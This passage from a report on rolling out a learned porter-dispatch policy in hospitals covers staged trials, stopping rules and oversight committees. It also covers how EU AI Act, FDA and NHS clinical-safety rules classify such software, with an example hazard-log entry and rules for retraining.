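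### From advice to limited control

Zhao recommends moving from silent use to limited decision support and then to a controlled trial, as the risk permits. For porter dispatch, the live part could have three stages.

| Stage | What the policy does | Outcomes to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Proposes assignments in one building; dispatchers decide | Overrides and their reasons, unsafe proposals, time per decision |
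| 2. Routine goods | Assigns non-urgent specimens, medicines and equipment | Urgent waits across the hospital, oldest open job, porters' workload |
| 3. Routine patients | Also assigns patients who need no monitoring or trained escort | The same, plus adverse events, missed scanner slots and waits on the worst-served ward |

Even at stage 2, the policy can delay urgent patients, because it may send the last free porter away with a wheelchair. The hospital therefore has to measure waits for all jobs, including those that people still assign. It could also copy the Swedish ambulance services and keep a porter or two in reserve for urgent calls.

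DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early live studies of AI decision support, fits stage 1. Researchers following it report how people used the system, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. A randomised trial at stage 2 or 3 would come under CONSORT-AI, which extends the standard checklist for trial reports to include the software version and an analysis of the software's errors. Both guidelines cover only reporting, so neither sets a level of harm at which a trial must stop.

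The hospital should write its stopping rules before the first live assignment. Some events should stop the policy at once, such as a monitored patient leaving a ward with an untrained porter because the policy assigned one. For more gradual harm, the hospital should set a limit on the number of late urgent jobs per week. If 1% of 500 urgent jobs a week are late under the old method, the average is five. With a rule to stop at 13 or more, checked weekly, chance alone would stop a harmless policy about 5% of the time over six months. If the policy doubles the average to ten, each week has a 21% chance of triggering the rule, so detection takes about five weeks. A limit of 10 would catch the doubling in about two weeks but would probably stop a harmless policy within six months. Late jobs cluster on bad nights, so the hospital should check any such limit against its own past weeks.

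Good early results are not a reason to end the trial sooner, because the hospital would then have even less evidence about rare harm.

The dispatcher on duty should be able to switch to the fallback rule without asking anyone. A monitoring committee should review the results and decide whether the policy may restart or move to the next stage. The committee should include at least a senior nurse, a porter, a statistician and someone responsible for patient safety. The policy's developers and supplier can give evidence to the committee but should not vote.

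The policy should stay fixed during each stage. Spangler and colleagues froze the design of their program, but the monitoring committee kept checking whether its scores still matched how ill patients turned out to be. The researchers retrained the program twice on newer data, once after signs of decline and once when the second region joined. A hospital may also need to retrain its policy, although doing so restarts the count of uneventful transports.

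## What law and safety standards require

A hospital could use nearly the same rollout program to dispatch porters, to dispatch delivery robots, or to decide which emergency patient a doctor sees next. The legal duties would differ, because they depend mainly on what the software decides. The table shows the likely legal position in each case.

| Use | European Union | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
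| Assigning porters | High-risk if it uses or monitors porters' individual behaviour, otherwise probably not | Probably not a medical device | Clinical safety case |
| Assigning delivery robots | Machinery law covers the robots, and assigning jobs is not a safety function | Probably not a medical device | Clinical safety case, plus machinery law for the robots |
| Ranking emergency patients | High-risk | Probably a medical device | Clinical safety case, possibly medical-device law too |

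### Assigning work to porters in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people from the definition of an AI system, so a rule that sends the nearest porter probably isn't one, but a learned policy is.

The high-risk uses in the European Union's *Annex III* include AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance (point 4(b)). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the limits of these categories. Applied to porters, they suggest the following.

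| What the policy uses to choose a porter | High-risk under point 4(b)? |
|---|---|
| Distance to the pickup | Generally not |
| Whether the porter is free | No |
| A required qualification, such as training for monitored patients | No |
| How often the porter declines jobs | Yes |
| The porter's past punctuality or speed | Yes |
| A lifting restriction due to a disability | Probably |
| The porter's sex, when a patient asks for a female porter | Probably |

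The last two rows are inferences from the draft's statement that characteristics protected by discrimination law count as personal traits. By that reasoning, even a humane rule, such as not assigning heavy beds to a porter with a permanent back injury, could make a dispatch system high-risk.

A learned policy could also cross this legal threshold without anyone intending it. If its inputs include each porter's identity, it may learn to give a slow porter fewer urgent jobs. Designers can prevent this by giving the policy only locations, availability and qualifications, but it may then predict less accurately when each porter will be free.

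Monitoring alone makes a system high-risk. The draft counts tasks completed as a measure of performance, so an AI dispatcher that also scores porters on jobs per hour would be covered even if it ignored the scores when assigning work. Systems used exclusively for medical or safety reasons are exempt. A hospital that keeps detailed dispatch logs to investigate late transfers should therefore not also use them for staff appraisals.

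Splitting the software into parts doesn't help, because under the draft, a module that scores porters' reliability and another that uses the scores to assign jobs count as a single system.

### Emergency patients and robots in the European Union

Point 5(d) covers AI that dispatches emergency first response services or sets their priority, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". In its draft, the Commission interprets this last phrase as covering triage systems themselves, although it literally refers to dispatching them. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system is software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making any clinical assessment.

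Porters are not a first response service in the usual sense, and the draft excludes two other kinds of hospital logistics from point 5(d), estimating healing times for bed management and scheduling appointments. But one reason it gives for excluding appointments is that they do not relate to life-threatening emergencies, and some transfers to a scanner do.

A dispatcher that prioritises emergency patients indirectly is difficult to classify. Suppose two patients in the emergency department are marked "very urgent", both need a CT scan, and only one porter is free. A nurse assigned the labels, but the policy decides who goes first. The draft has no example like this. The more the policy relies on medical details to make that choice, the closer it comes to the prioritisation software that the draft classifies as high-risk.

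Keeping a person in charge doesn't change the classification, because a policy that only advises a dispatcher has the same intended purpose as one that assigns jobs itself. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exempting them. The Act does exempt some listed systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never systems that profile people. Profiling includes automatically predicting a person's work performance.

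For robots, the main issue is whether the AI is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that a safety function must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. A program that chooses which robot carries a specimen is therefore not a safety component, but AI that detects people in the robot's path would be.

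The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that an amendment moved these requirements to machinery law so that a manufacturer does not need two separate assessments. The European Commission still has to write the new AI requirements for machinery.

Point 4(b) does not cover sending robots to jobs, because robots have no employment rights. But porters have to load the robots, and a fleet program that chooses which porter loads each one is allocating work to people.

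### Duties and dates

The duties for high-risk systems fall on both the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the hospital. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists among these duties risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. The provider must also prepare technical documentation and test the system's accuracy and robustness. The hospital must assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system affects staff, Article 26 also requires the hospital to inform the porters and their representatives before using it.

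For these uses, the provider normally checks its own compliance without an outside body, so a high-risk label doesn't mean that an independent expert has examined the dispatch policy.

The duties for systems in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027. A program that ranks patients falls under the rules for regulated products, which start on 2 August 2028, if it is a medical device subject to an outside assessment. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that these dates are fixed and do not depend on the technical standards being ready. As of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its final classification guidelines, so the limits described above could still change.

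The technical standards are also late. A provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers a provider's quality management, and the rest were still in development.

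### Administrative software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software for "administrative support of a health care facility". The exclusion, in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, lists appointment schedules, admissions, inventory management and laboratory workflow among its examples. The list doesn't mention porters but is not exhaustive, and assigning a porter to a job that a nurse has already requested and prioritised resembles the listed tasks.

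The exclusion becomes doubtful when the software uses medical data to set priorities. The FDA regulates programs that analyse scans for signs of conditions such as stroke and alert a specialist to look at those patients sooner. These programs affect the order in which patients receive attention, but interpreting a medical image is not an administrative task. Dispatch software that used vital signs to decide which patient should reach the scanner first would raise the same problem.

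A second exclusion covers some software that advises clinicians. The clinician must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, and software that analyses medical images does not qualify. A policy that dispatches automatically could not qualify because it doesn't advise anyone. Software that advises on emergency patients might not qualify either, since a nurse with a minute to decide may not have time to review the reasons.

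If a product combines porter assignment with a patient risk score, the FDA can regulate the score as a device without regulating the assignment function, though it may consider how one affects the other. The European Commission, by contrast, classifies connected parts together.

Software outside FDA regulation can still come under a hospital's own governance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on responsible use of AI in both clinical and operational tools. They expect hospitals to name people responsible for AI, assess risks and bias, test tools in local conditions, monitor them once they are in use, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and sets no performance threshold, such as a maximum share of late urgent transfers.

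### Safety cases in England

England's safety requirements depend less on whether software is AI. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A written rule and a learned policy can cause the same dangerous delay, so both need the same kind of assessment.

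A supplier would have a weak case for classing porter dispatch software as logistics rather than health IT if it assigns patient transfers, because a late transfer can delay treatment. The case is stronger if the software only assigns the return of empty wheelchairs, although a late return can still leave a ward without one.

Each organisation keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how serious it would be, and what controls reduce the risk. A safety case report sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management, approves these documents. Both logs are needed because the supplier's officer knows how the policy was trained, and the hospital's officer knows which lift is unreliable and how many porters work at night.

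The standards are under review, and a consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Hospitals and suppliers have to follow the existing standards until NHS England issues revised versions.

### A hazard-log entry for a postponed transfer

The earlier example of one urgent patient and a stream of specimen runs would make a suitable entry. The details below are invented.

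| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The policy repeatedly postpones an urgent patient transfer |
| Possible harm | A patient with bleeding in the brain reaches the scanner too late for effective treatment |
| Causes | The reward gives too little weight to urgent waits; short jobs keep arriving; the wait restarts when a nurse re-enters the request |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood high: rating 4 of 5 |
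| Design controls | Maximum wait for urgent jobs; original request time kept when a request is re-entered |
| Hospital controls | One porter kept in reserve; alert to the named shift coordinator after 10 minutes, who can send a nurse |
| Evidence | Simulated surge with a new specimen run every 5 minutes; test of re-entered requests; live record of urgent waits |
| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood low: rating 3 of 5 |
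| Owner and next review | Clinical safety officer; before any retraining or change to the reward |

The ratings follow the example matrix in the NHS guidance. None of these controls makes a missed scan less harmful, so the severity stays the same and only the likelihood falls. A rating of 4 requires further action. A rating of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, so the officer must either explain why it is impractical or add another control, such as a second porter in reserve.

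To lower the rating to 2, the officer would have to justify a likelihood of "very low". Suppose the hospital has 500 urgent jobs a week and sees no dangerous postponement in six weeks. If those 3,000 jobs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000, or one dangerous postponement every two weeks. Six weeks without a dangerous postponement are therefore not enough to justify "very low", and the officer would also need to rely on the tests of the controls.

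The entry should also describe how each control can fail. The alert doesn't help if the coordinator has 40 others on the screen, and the reserve porter may lack the training to accompany this patient. A log that lists only "maximum wait rule" would omit both problems.

### Why robot standards leave out dispatch

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers hazards such as collisions, crushing and falling loads, and sets requirements for braking, speed control and detecting people. It does not cover the additional hazards of areas open to the public, and instead refers to ISO 13482, a standard for robots that work close to people. The difference matters in a hospital because visitors, including those with walking frames, have not been trained to behave around the robots.

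These standards address the risk of the machine hurting someone. A robot that stops correctly for every pedestrian can comply even if it delivers a blood sample two hours late. Its protective functions also have to work whatever job it receives, so a bad dispatch decision should not be able to make it drive into a person. For this reason, the person-detection system is usually separate from the fleet software.

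Dispatch can still create physical risks that a test of one robot would miss. Sending six robots to the same corridor might block a bed on its way to theatre, even if each robot stops safely. The robot's certificate does not cover this risk, so the hospital should record it in its hazard log and limit the number of robots in each corridor.

### Retraining after approval

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and documented in the first assessment. For example, a provider could plan to retrain the policy each month on the latest six months of records, keep the same inputs and reward, and require each new version to pass a fixed set of tests. Adding each porter's past speed as an input would go beyond that plan.

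Retraining can also change who is responsible. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that a deployer who modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's obligations. A hospital that retrains a supplier's policy on its own records should therefore agree with the supplier beforehand whether the supplier's documented plan covers the retraining.

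High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to The Legal 500, systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a dispatch system isn't high-risk, retraining it needs no new assessment under the Act, but the hospital should check whether using different data has made the new version high-risk.

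The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it do not need a new application. Other significant changes may need one. Porter dispatch software that falls under the administrative exclusion has no FDA approval to renew, so the hospital and its supplier are responsible for checking a retrained version.

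England's standards require the supplier and the hospital to reassess the risks when the software changes. If the policy is retrained, they must repeat the tests in the hazard log, because the new version may delay patients whom the old one served promptly. This process suits a policy that stays fixed between releases better than one that learns during use, which could change after the officer has signed the safety case. According to HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards*, the standards are under review partly because software development has moved away from the traditional "waterfall" style, in which each stage is finished before the next begins.
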